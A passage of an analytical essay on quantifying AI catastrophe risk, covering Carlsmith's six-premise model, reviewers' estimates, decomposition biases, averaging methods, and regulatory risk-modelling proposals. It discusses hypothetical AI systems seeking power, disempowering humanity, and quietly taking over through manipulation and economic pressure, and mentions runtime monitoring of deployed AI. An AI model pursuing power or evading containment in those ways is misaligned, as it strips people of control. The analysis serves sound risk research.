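Soares then tried the six-premise version, choosing numbers quickly, and got 69 percent. Going from three steps to six lowered his estimate by 8 points, but he and Carlsmith differ by 72 points on the three-step version. The number of steps therefore probably doesn't explain most of their disagreement. The fallacy could still have affected Carlsmith's estimate, because it is supposed to affect people who are unwilling to assign probabilities as high as 95 or 100 percent, and Soares is willing to. Carlsmith got 5 percent with both versions, but that is weak evidence against the fallacy because he deliberately made his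 two sets of numbers agree. A fair test would randomly assign people to one version or the other.

Carlsmith's main reply is that some arguments do have many steps. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it makes sense to multiply the probabilities. Doing this well requires splitting the argument into steps that are actually distinct, and making any factor that affects several steps a separate premise. For example, if Trump's chances at every stage depended on whether he was an effective campaigner, a forecaster should consider that question first.

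The same dispute has since come up again over a five-stage argument by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objects that even a 90 percent chance of disaster at every stage gives only 59 percent overall. The arithmetic is right, and 59 percent is the correct answer if all five things must go wrong and each has a 90 percent chance given the ones before. The objection works only if the true chances are higher or disaster can happen without all five stages.

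### Writing down the steps to safety

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, had a different complaint. Carlsmith's premises trace how a catastrophe would happen, so a reader looks for steps that might not happen. Lifland wanted Carlsmith to ask how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely and stays that way. He compares the future to a strategy board game, in which good players think about positions from which they can expect to win.

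The last column of the first table shows why this matters. On Carlsmith's figures, the chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe is a sum:

35 + 13 + 31 + 7 + 8 + 0.3 = about 95 percent

Safety needs just one of the six premises to fail. Each added premise is another way to be saved.

We can also write safety as a product. Suppose that people can build APS systems by 2070, and that lasting safety then requires three things. Someone must work out how to build such systems safely before dangerous ones spread. Every developer able to build them must use that method or be stopped. And the arrangement must last. Give each a 70 percent chance, given the ones before, which sounds cautious but hopeful. The chance of safety is then 34 percent. Adding the 35 percent chance that nobody can build APS systems in time gives:

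0.35 + 0.65 × 0.34 = about 57 percent

The 70 percent figures are invented, but someone could easily accept both them and Carlsmith's figures. That person would then believe in a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a 57 percent chance of safety, which leaves 38 percent unaccounted for. The missing 38 percent must come from catastrophes that skip one of Carlsmith's six premises or safe futures that skip one of these three steps, or else the person should change some of the numbers.

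Soares made the same point with his own list, in which survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which he stressed were not his real views, humanity has a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't strictly require all three, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. This is a good reply, and it applies one of Yudkowsky's criticisms to the opposite case, since a list of steps to safety can also overlook other routes.

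Which version is more natural depends on how many developers must succeed. If ten developers each independently had a 95 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and one failure were enough to doom everyone, the chance that all ten would avoid it would be about 60 percent. Lifland thinks readers of Carlsmith's chain tend to picture one system or group of systems, and so underrate this problem. But if other people and AI systems can contain a single failure, ten developers may be safer than one. This question enters Carlsmith's model in the fifth premise, though the premise doesn't mention the number of developers.

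Carlsmith resisted part of Lifland's proposal because asking for a future that fulfils humanity's potential would bring in human misuse of AI, disasters unrelated to AI and futures that are merely disappointing. Lifland accepted that this would make the project harder, but maintained that people still need to know which states are stable enough to prevent catastrophe. This narrower version of the proposal seems right to me.

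### Where the reviewers disagreed

The best defence of Carlsmith's model is that it lets people find out why they disagree. Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews of the report, with overall risk estimates ranging from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. The reviewers' estimates for each premise help explain that range.

The table below includes the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the philosophers David Wallace and Christian Tarsney, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario. The last row gives the May 2023 median answers of a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

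| | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Premise 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
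| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Wallace and Tarsney have similar totals, but Wallace's is low because he doubted that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070. If both learned that somebody could, and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17 percent and Tarsney's to only 6. We couldn't work out this difference from their totals alone.

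In practice they would probably change other figures as well. The premise covers any date up to 2070, and anyone who learned that APS systems were coming soon would expect less time to make them safe. Soares said he would give much better odds if the systems arrived after 2070.

The superforecasters assigned higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three. They thought dangerous systems were more likely, but expected people to cope better with them. Their 40 percent for the sixth premise is partly a moral judgement about how bad it would be for AI systems to replace humans in control, and a good forecasting record is only weak evidence that someone makes such judgements well.

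The exchange between Carlsmith and Soares shows how a premise can focus an argument. Carlsmith expected serious accidents to provoke a strong response, as the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did. Soares pointed to the coronavirus, which had cost trillions of dollars, and predicted that governments would not even respond by banning research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also doubted that many accidents would be the right size, because an AI system that could do a trillion dollars of damage could probably do far more. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and said he was considering revising his fifth figure, because trillion-dollar damage and total disempowerment might occur together more often than he had assumed.

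The reviews also contain some support for the multiple-stage charge. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2 percent, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1 percent. Both products are lower than the overall estimates, as Yudkowsky would predict. But Kokotajlo's overall estimate may have included other routes to catastrophe, in which case his figures are consistent, and the product of the superforecasters' medians doesn't have to equal the median of their individual products.

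### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

Psychologists have tested this for quantities that people can look up. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) had people estimate unfamiliar numbers either directly or by answering smaller questions, which generally led to better estimates. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) studied when this works, using over a thousand estimates from 280 people. Splitting the question helped when the answer was a very large number that people were very unsure about, but it often made estimates worse for other questions.

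Splitting a question into steps helps when people know more about the steps than about the question itself. Most people have no idea how many rolls of film a country uses in a year, but they can guess how many families it has and how many of them own a camera. Trends in AI progress give people some basis for judging Carlsmith's first premise, but it isn't obvious that anyone can judge the third more reliably than the overall risk.

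Other experiments have found that describing an event in more detail, by listing its parts, makes it seem more likely. For *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death. One group put the chance that a random death was due to natural causes at 58 percent. Another group estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 percent.

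People also assign too little probability to causes that a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people possible reasons why a car won't start, under headings such as the battery and the fuel system. When the researchers removed several headings, people should have moved the full probability of those causes to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it.

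Both results matter when choosing whether to write a chain of steps to catastrophe or to safety. Six premises, each with its own reasons for doubt, amount to a detailed list of ways things could turn out well, so they may make safety seem more likely. A list of ways an AI system could seize power would probably have the opposite effect. Readers are likely to give too little weight to routes on neither list, even if they know those routes exist.

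A third group of experiments supports multiplying the steps. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel found that most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red than on drawing one once from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins about 48 percent of the time and the second wins 50 percent. People seem to start from 90 percent and not reduce it enough for the seven draws.

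A vivid story can have a similar effect on experts. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union the following year. Forecasters asked about both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break gave the combination a higher probability, on average, than others gave the break alone. The combination cannot be more probable, because the break could also happen without an invasion.

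When a six-step product comes out well below someone's direct estimate, we can't tell from the gap which number is wrong. The person may have set the probability of each step too low, as Yudkowsky says, or may have found the whole story too convincing, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did. We know the product is right for Bar-Hillel's marbles because we know what is in the bag and that every draw is independent. We have no such assurance about Carlsmith's premises. The most useful response to a gap like Kokotajlo's is to ask him which other routes make up the missing 21 points and, if he can't name any, which of the six figures he would raise.

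## What changes when uncertainty is put into the product?

A natural improvement on Carlsmith's six point estimates is to replace each with a distribution and multiply the distributions. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had already done this with the Drake equation.

### Why an empty galaxy need not be surprising

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where the aliens were. The Fermi paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one should produce many civilisations, yet nobody has found a sign of any. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from multiplying best guesses as if they were certain.

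"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with a toy model in which a star must pass nine steps to produce a civilisation. The chance of passing each step is unknown, but is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each step is 0.1, which gives a star a one in a billion chance of passing all nine, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. On these figures, the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10^44.

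A Monte Carlo simulation draws each of the nine chances at random from its range. A few low draws are enough to make the product tiny, and 21 percent of the simulated galaxies are empty. The average number of civilisations is still 100, because a few galaxies contain thousands, but the median galaxy has about nine.

Sandberg and colleagues then added uncertainty to the real equation in two ways. First, they collected published estimates of each factor, repeatedly picked one at random for every factor, and multiplied them. The mean result was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30 percent of the results were below one. Second, they used their own judgement of what scientists know. That gave a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32, and a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

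Nearly all of this second result comes from the estimate for the origin of life. For the rate at which life starts on a habitable planet, the paper uses a bell curve centred on once per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. High draws add almost nothing, because the share of planets with life can't exceed 1, but low draws can make life extremely rare. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic published estimate, the chance of our being alone was 41 percent.

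So the 52 percent is only as reliable as the claim that we know this little about how life begins. The paper's reason for that claim is that the rate may fall exponentially with the size of the chemical structures that had to form by chance, so modest uncertainty about the size becomes enormous uncertainty about the rate. A biochemist who thought the rate was known to within a few orders of magnitude would get a much lower figure. But the general point doesn't require 50 orders of magnitude of uncertainty, as the toy model shows.

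### From aliens to AI

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which the health economist Alex Bates posted under the name Froolow, applied the same method to Carlsmith's argument. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. His six questions were conditional on advanced AI being invented and excluded catastrophes that someone had ordered an AI to cause. He combined the answers to each question into one typical figure, then multiplied the six figures to get 18.7 percent.

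He then created 5,000 imaginary respondents, each with six answers drawn at random from different people's replies. Just over half of them had an overall risk below 3 percent, while about one in twenty had a risk of 50 percent or more. His headline estimate was 1.6 percent, and he concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is under 3 percent. The essay won a $25,000 third prize from Open Philanthropy, although the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

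Bates is right that one low estimate can make the whole product low. Four steps at 60 percent followed by one at 10 percent give a product of 1.3 percent, and no later step can raise it, since even a step at 100 percent leaves it unchanged. This is why so many of his imaginary respondents ended up with low totals.

The 1.6 percent, however, depends on how he averaged those totals. He used the geometric mean of odds, which meant converting each probability into odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the appropriate root, and converting the result back into a probability. For chances of 1 percent and 50 percent, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and this method gives about 9 percent, while the ordinary average is 25.5 percent. The ordinary average of his 5,000 totals was 9.65 percent, six times the 1.6 percent figure.

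### The mean stays where it was

A standard formula explains the gap. For any two uncertain quantities X and Y:

mean of (X × Y) = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive when X and Y tend to be high together, and zero when they are independent. So if the steps are independent, replacing each number with a distribution that has the same mean does not change the mean of the product, however wide the distributions are.

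Bates's own data confirm this. In reply to a reader, he multiplied the ordinary averages of the answers to the six questions and got 9.74 percent, almost exactly the simulation's 9.65. Two changes in averaging method, neither of them a discovery about AI, explain the whole fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent. His 18.7 percent used the geometric mean of odds for each question. Switching to ordinary averages there lowers the result to 9.7, and switching back to the geometric mean of odds for the final totals lowers it to 1.6.

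The low headline estimate also depends on a few very low answers. When another reader asked Bates to drop the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, his estimate rose from 1.6 percent to around 7 percent.

In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander reproduced the effect with Carlsmith's original figures. As they widened the distributions around his six numbers, the median risk fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, while the mean hardly changed. They concluded that being less sure of our beliefs doesn't make the world safer.

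Their best evidence is that the effect reverses when the question is reversed. If two independent steps are each equally likely to have a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance, the four possible products are 81, 9, 9 and 1 percent, with a mean of 25 and a median of 9. If both steps are needed for catastrophe, the median risk is 9 percent. If both are needed for safety, the median chance of safety is 9 percent, so the median risk is 91 percent. Someone reporting medians could therefore make uncertainty look reassuring or alarming by choosing which outcome to write as a product. The mean risks, 25 and 75 percent, are the same as if we ignored the uncertainty and entered 50 percent for each step.

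The uncertainty matters for the question about aliens because we want to know how likely it is that the number of civilisations is below one, and that depends on how much of the distribution lies at the low end. But the chance of an AI catastrophe is already a probability, so we combine its possible values by taking their mean, weighted by how likely each one is.

### Which summary for which decision

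In discussing his essay, Bates gave the example of a neighbourhood where a house has a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that one bad electrician wired some of the houses, and that those have a 50 percent chance while the rest have a 1 percent chance. For the average to be 10 percent, the bad electrician must have wired about 18 of every 100 houses.

An insurer covering a hundred of these houses should expect about ten fires a year, nine of them in the badly wired houses, so the arithmetic mean risk is about 10 percent. The median risk is 1 percent, and the geometric mean of odds gives 2.3 percent. An insurer who based premiums on either of these lower figures would soon go bankrupt. Anyone placing a bet or deciding how much to spend on prevention also needs the arithmetic mean.

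The owner of one house must also decide whether to pay for an inspection. The mean risk is little help, because a mean of 10 percent could also come from a hundred identical houses that each have a 10 percent risk, in which case the inspector would find nothing. The owner needs the distribution of possible risks. So does anyone who wants to know whether the risk is above a fixed limit, although the median is enough to show which side of the limit the risk is more likely to be on.

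Bates cared less about the 1.6 percent than about persuading funders to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, since they require different plans. In his results, the question that best distinguished the two worlds was whether people could contain an AI system that was already seeking power. His advice to funders is the strongest part of his case, and it doesn't depend on which average he reports.

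This result depends on treating a spread of opinions as a spread of possible worlds. A respondent who answers 50 percent may think that the outcome is a coin toss whatever we learn, or that the problem is either very easy or very hard and research could tell us which. Research would be valuable only in the second case, but the survey recorded both views as 50 percent.

The geometric mean of odds can also reasonably be defended as a way to pool several people's forecasts of the same event. Its supporters cite two large comparisons in which it beat the simple average. But this evidence supports applying it to each real person's overall estimate, and most of Bates's imaginary respondents held a combination of views that nobody in the survey held.

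### When the steps share a cause

Suppose again that two steps each have an average chance of 50 percent, but that both chances now depend on one hidden fact. If the fact is unfavourable, both are 90 percent, and if it is favourable, both are 10. The two cases are equally likely, so the chance that both steps happen is:

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.41

Multiplying the averages gives only 0.25. The missing 0.16 is the covariance. With six such steps the error becomes enormous:

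(0.9^6 + 0.1^6) / 2 = about 27 percent

0.5^6 = about 1.6 percent

(That the second figure matches Bates's headline is a coincidence.)

Multiplying still works if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Once the first step has happened, the unfavourable case is nine times as likely as the favourable one, so the chance of the second step is 82 percent. A careful forecaster would enter 50, 82, 89, 90, 90 and 90 percent, and the product would be 27 percent. Entering 50 percent every time would be the incomplete conditioning that Yudkowsky warned about.

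In AI risk, the obvious candidate for a hidden fact is the difficulty of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment is very hard, safe systems will be harder to build than dangerous ones, more deployed systems will seek power, and attempts to correct them will fail more often. The speed of progress could work the same way, since a sudden jump in ability would leave less time to test systems before deployment and to respond afterwards.

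A shared cause can also make one step more likely and another less likely. If one step's chance is always 90 percent when the other's is 10, the joint chance is 9 percent, and multiplying the average chances overstates it. This might happen if early accidents frighten governments, so that the easier it is for AI systems to do visible damage, the harder people work to contain them. The list of steps alone isn't enough to tell whether the correlation is positive or negative.

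Bates accepted that correlation was the strongest objection to his essay, and readers got him to calculate how much it mattered. He multiplied each respondent's own six answers together instead of mixing answers from different people.

| How the six answers are combined | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random from different people | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Kept together for each person | 17.3% | 2.3% |

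Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the ordinary average, because people who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to others. The comparison is inexact because some replies are missing. Bates thought an error of this size was tolerable when everyone's uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more. That is reasonable for a rough estimate, but less so for an essay whose headline was a reduction of about that size.

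Whether the mixing is a mistake depends on why the answers are correlated. It removes a bias if some people are gloomy by temperament, but it discards the reason for their view if they are gloomy because they think alignment is hard. The second explanation seems likelier for much of the pattern, since most of the correlations Bates found involved the question about alignment. Correlation is less of a problem for the alien calculation. Sandberg and colleagues tested two common causes, life spreading between planets and bursts of radiation sterilising many planets at once, and found only modest effects.

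### A race instead of a chain

All of these calculations keep Carlsmith's steps and change only the numbers. In a second essay, Bates kept the average chances the same and changed the structure.

Bates compares Carlsmith's chain to a hurdles race with one runner. The runner is AI, each premise is a hurdle, and if the runner clears them all, humanity loses. But in a real race it matters who finishes first. Researchers might solve the alignment problem before any catastrophe occurs, or a disaster unrelated to AI might come before either. So he uses three runners, one for each outcome, and gives every stage a duration as well as a chance of success.

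The same survey supplied the dates. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one came, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that used only those medians, the solution would always arrive a few years too late. But individual answers varied widely, and about a fifth of respondents put the solution before the catastrophe. Bates ran the model thousands of times with dates drawn from the survey, holding the other probabilities at their means so that sampling them could not explain the result. The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8 percent to 6.7 percent.

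Unlike the fall to 1.6 percent, this is a real change in the mean. The chain counts every completed sequence of hurdles as a catastrophe, and the race removes those in which something else happened first. Some of the removed probability moved to nuclear war and other disasters, so not all of the reduction is an improvement. The race can also be used to estimate the effect of delay, which the chain can't. Moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk in the race.

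The size of the reduction is open to doubt. In the model, a solution to alignment arrives all at once and removes the danger completely, as though every developer adopted it that day. Respondents who gave a low chance that deployed systems would seek power may also have done so because they expected a solution in time, in which case the race model counts that solution twice. And both of Bates's models treat AI as a single runner. If containing one dangerous system does nothing to contain the next, the models should include more runners, which would raise the risk.

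Bates concluded more broadly that people who discuss AI risk check a model's parameters and neglect its structure. He had searched the main online forums and found many methods for choosing the numbers, including expert surveys, prediction markets and historical comparisons, but only one published model that set out the steps with probabilities attached, Carlsmith's. Ten reviewers had offered their own figures for that model without substantially revising its steps. Bates's conclusion is a little hard on the reviewers, since Soares and Lifland both criticized the structure in words, and Bates praises Soares for it. But neither built a full rival model, so nobody could see how much their criticisms would change the answer. Bates could calculate the effect of his one change, which moved the answer by a third.

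### Putting conflicting experts into one model

Martin, Chrisman and Englander built their model as part of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project. It runs in Analytica, a program that displays a model as a diagram of linked variables, so readers who can't program can follow the calculation and change the inputs with sliders. They were impressed by how such models had helped elsewhere. Oil companies, fishermen and environmental groups had argued for decades about what to do with old drilling platforms off Santa Barbara. After they used a model to argue about particular assumptions, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan.

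The model first fits a curve to the spread of estimates that Carlsmith's reviewers gave for each premise. It uses a bell curve for the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 100 percent. It then multiplies random draws from the six curves. Finally, the user decides how much weight to give each reviewer, and how much to give Carlsmith's whole chain of premises against what forecasters call the outside view, meaning evidence from comparable cases. This evidence includes the track records of predictions about doom and about revolutionary technologies, and what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species appeared.

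The weights can matter as much as anything in the chain. Suppose the chain gives 5 percent and the outside view gives 1 percent. Their weighted average is 4 percent if the chain counts three times as much as the outside view, and 3 percent if they count equally. Participants in a later workshop on the model recommended equal weights. No data settle the choice, but two people who disagree can at least see whether they disagree about a premise or about how much to trust this kind of argument.

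The first two stages repeat the problem with Bates's imaginary respondents. Martin and colleagues report a median of about 9 percent among the reviewers, but their fitted curve implies that half of all experts would put the risk below 1 percent. Much of the difference arises because the model draws the six answers independently, so it rarely produces anyone as consistently worried as Kokotajlo. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are probably correlated and that their model leaves this out.

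They also meant to treat several detailed models as competing experts, but had only Carlsmith's to include. Workshop participants found that it fit some scenarios poorly. In one, AI systems take over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, and might never do the trillion dollars of visible damage that the fourth premise requires. Someone who thinks that scenario is likely can't show this by moving the slider for the fourth premise, because a lower setting reduces the estimated risk.

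## Are AI risk estimates reliable enough for regulation?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it commit to developing scenarios for each of these risks, modelling and estimating it, and deciding whether it is acceptable before they put a model on the market.

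Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting state that they assumed the obligations would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later.

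The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Their paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on what the state of the art is. Companies therefore have little guidance on which method to choose.

### How engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of accidents that were too rare to estimate from past accidents alone. They used probabilistic risk assessment, in which they break a rare accident into more common failures, estimate how often each one happens, and combine the results.

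A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail or if their shared power supply fails. If each pump has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, independently of the other, both fail 1 time in 100. If the power supply also fails 1 time in 100, cooling fails about 2 times in 100.

An event tree works forwards from a first fault. Say a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, cooling then fails 2 times in 100, and the containment building fails 1 time in 10 after that. The chance of a release of radiation in any year is:

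0.001 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 in a million

These numbers are invented, but the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied the same logic to real reactors, in the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree. Critics contested its probabilities, and a 1978 review led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Its ranking of dangers was still useful. The online post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts that the study found seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on. Four years after the study, the accident at Three Mile Island developed from such minor events.

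The method requires people to list in advance the ways a system can fail, because the total doesn't include the risk from any they miss. This is feasible for pumps and valves but much harder for a general-purpose AI system, which people can use for almost anything. Unlike mechanical parts, attackers also change their methods when defenders block one.

### Estimating harm from scenarios

One of the two leading proposals for AI comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method developed for cyberattacks.

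They begin by choosing scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are plausible and mostly have precedents. Next, they write each scenario as a product:

harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each stage, such as getting into a network and then spreading through it. The third step is to estimate every number for a world without AI assistance, using incident reports, case studies and past rates. The fourth is to pick an indicator of AI ability, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. In the fifth step, experts judge how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could do tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation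 combines the estimates.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises all four numbers by half, the harm rises to about $51 million, because 1.5 to the fourth power is about 5. Mistakes multiply in the same way, so a panel that overstates each number by half will overstate the harm about fivefold.

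The fifth step relies almost entirely on judgement, since nobody has data on how a benchmark score affects the success of ransomware. Each expert gives a best guess, a low and a high value, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the low and high values. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. A single scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. Nine human experts worked through one scenario, and language models acting as cybersecurity experts gave estimates for all nine. The simulation draws all of a scenario's numbers from one expert at a time, so it avoids mixing different experts' opinions, which lowered Bates's estimate of AI risk. But it leaves out some other connections between the numbers. For example,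 more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it succeeded more often.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm. One exception was espionage by the most capable states, where all four numbers went down, probably because of how the estimates were made rather than because AI makes espionage less harmful. The language models' estimates mostly showed little change, with an occasional loss from the trouble of using an AI tool, but their ranges were narrower and less lopsided than those of the baseline estimates, which was enough to lower the averages. Murray and colleagues explain this effect themselves, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

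The language models' estimates of probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often much lower. The experts also disagreed with each other most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the more capable AI systems that regulators most want to know about.

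The method's best feature is that its predictions can be tested. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly damage doesn't change, Murray and colleagues would count that as significant evidence against the model. One of their models predicts that once AI systems can do every task in a benchmark called BountyBench, a criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data. They expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice.

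A failed prediction would be hard to interpret. AI systems, attackers and defences change at the same time, and the risk models don't include new defences, so a modeller could always say that better defences had prevented the predicted harm. Controlled experiments would be a cleaner test. Researchers could publish a prediction of how much an AI system will help novice hackers with a task, then run the trial.

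In a smaller check of its review process, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to an expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, and catching the planted errors doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

### Networks that set off an alarm

The other leading proposal starts from the limits that AI companies set for themselves. Under many of these limits, a company promises to act when a model gives "meaningful" or "significant" help to an attacker, but doesn't say how much help that is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing such words with probabilities calculated by a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each circle stands for an uncertain quantity, and each arrow shows that one quantity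 affects the chances of another.

Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal information, makes a simple example. In an experiment the paper cites, people clicked on 54 percent of messages from an automated AI system and 12 percent of traditional ones. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that criminals have an AI system this good. The chance that a target clicks is:

0.3 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.12 = about 25 percent

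If new tests raise the estimated chance that criminals have the better system from 30 percent to 90 percent, the chance that a target clicks rises to about 50 percent. A regulator who had set the limit at 40 percent would then have to act. The network can also be used to update the estimate after a click. If a target clicks while the estimate is still 30 percent, the chance that criminals have the better system rises to 0.162/0.246, or about 66 percent.

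The numbers in a full network would come from tests of AI models, threat reports, incident records and experts. The proposal treats an expert's opinion as if it were a small set of data. Suppose an expert thinks 10 percent of attacks succeed, and the modeller gives this opinion the weight of 20 observations. The opinion then counts as 2 successes in 20 attacks. If records later show 24 successes in 80 real attacks, the combined estimate is 26 in 100. Real data gradually outweigh the opinion, which is sensible. But the opinion's weight depends on how confident the expert is, which may not match how accurate the expert is.

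Both proposals use Bayesian networks for their calculations, so they differ more in purpose than in mathematics.

| | Scenario-based estimation | Network for setting thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much harm does one type of attack cause, with and without AI? | Has the overall risk passed a limit that requires action? |
| Source of the numbers | Past incidents for the baseline, benchmarks for AI ability | Tests, threat reports and incident records |
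| Role of experts | Estimate how AI changes each number | Help to draw the network and fill gaps in the data |
| What would count against it | Yearly damage or trial results that differ from the prediction | Failure to predict new incidents from earlier data |
| Progress so far | Nine models with tentative results | An illustrative network for phishing |

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* lists several tests for a finished network. Experts could check that it looks right, leaves out nothing important and matches known patterns of attack, and modellers could compare its output with other measures of risk. Only one test compares its predictions with later events. The final output may be the chance that risk is "intolerable", and nobody can observe whether a risk was intolerable the way they can observe a click, so they can score only the network's other predictions. The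 paper accepts that society has to decide what is intolerable.

The size of a Bayesian network is also a problem. A yes-or-no quantity that depends on ten others needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of their values. Standard networks can't contain loops, so they have trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

### What the experts at the workshop concluded

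The 22 experts could not solve the problem of how to validate AI risk models. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that concern regulators have not happened, and the models exist to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest two partial substitutes. Modellers can test whether a result holds when the inputs change, though this shows only that the model is stable, not that it is right. They can also check individual parts of a model against randomised trials.

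A mathematical proof can't replace validation. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that continuously monitors a deployed AI and keeps its risk within a budget, and proves guarantees about that system. The guarantees depend on stated assumptions, and the system has to infer the risk from the AI's behaviour because it can't observe it directly. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) adds a multiplier between 0 and 2 to the usual equation for risk, to represent how well an AI system, its operators and their organisation work together. Training and safety culture matter, but the multiplier has no natural unit, much like the "location" that Romer criticised. Two assessors who chose 0.8 and 1.2 would have trouble finding a measurement to settle their disagreement.

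The experts thought it more practical to keep track of assumptions. Modellers would record the evidence for each number in a model and how confident they were in it. When a new AI model or a new kind of attack appeared, they could look up which numbers it called into question. The participants generally wanted to update models after events like these, not only on a fixed schedule. This seems the most useful of the workshop's ideas, because it would have revealed the doomsday equation's false premise long before the population totals did.

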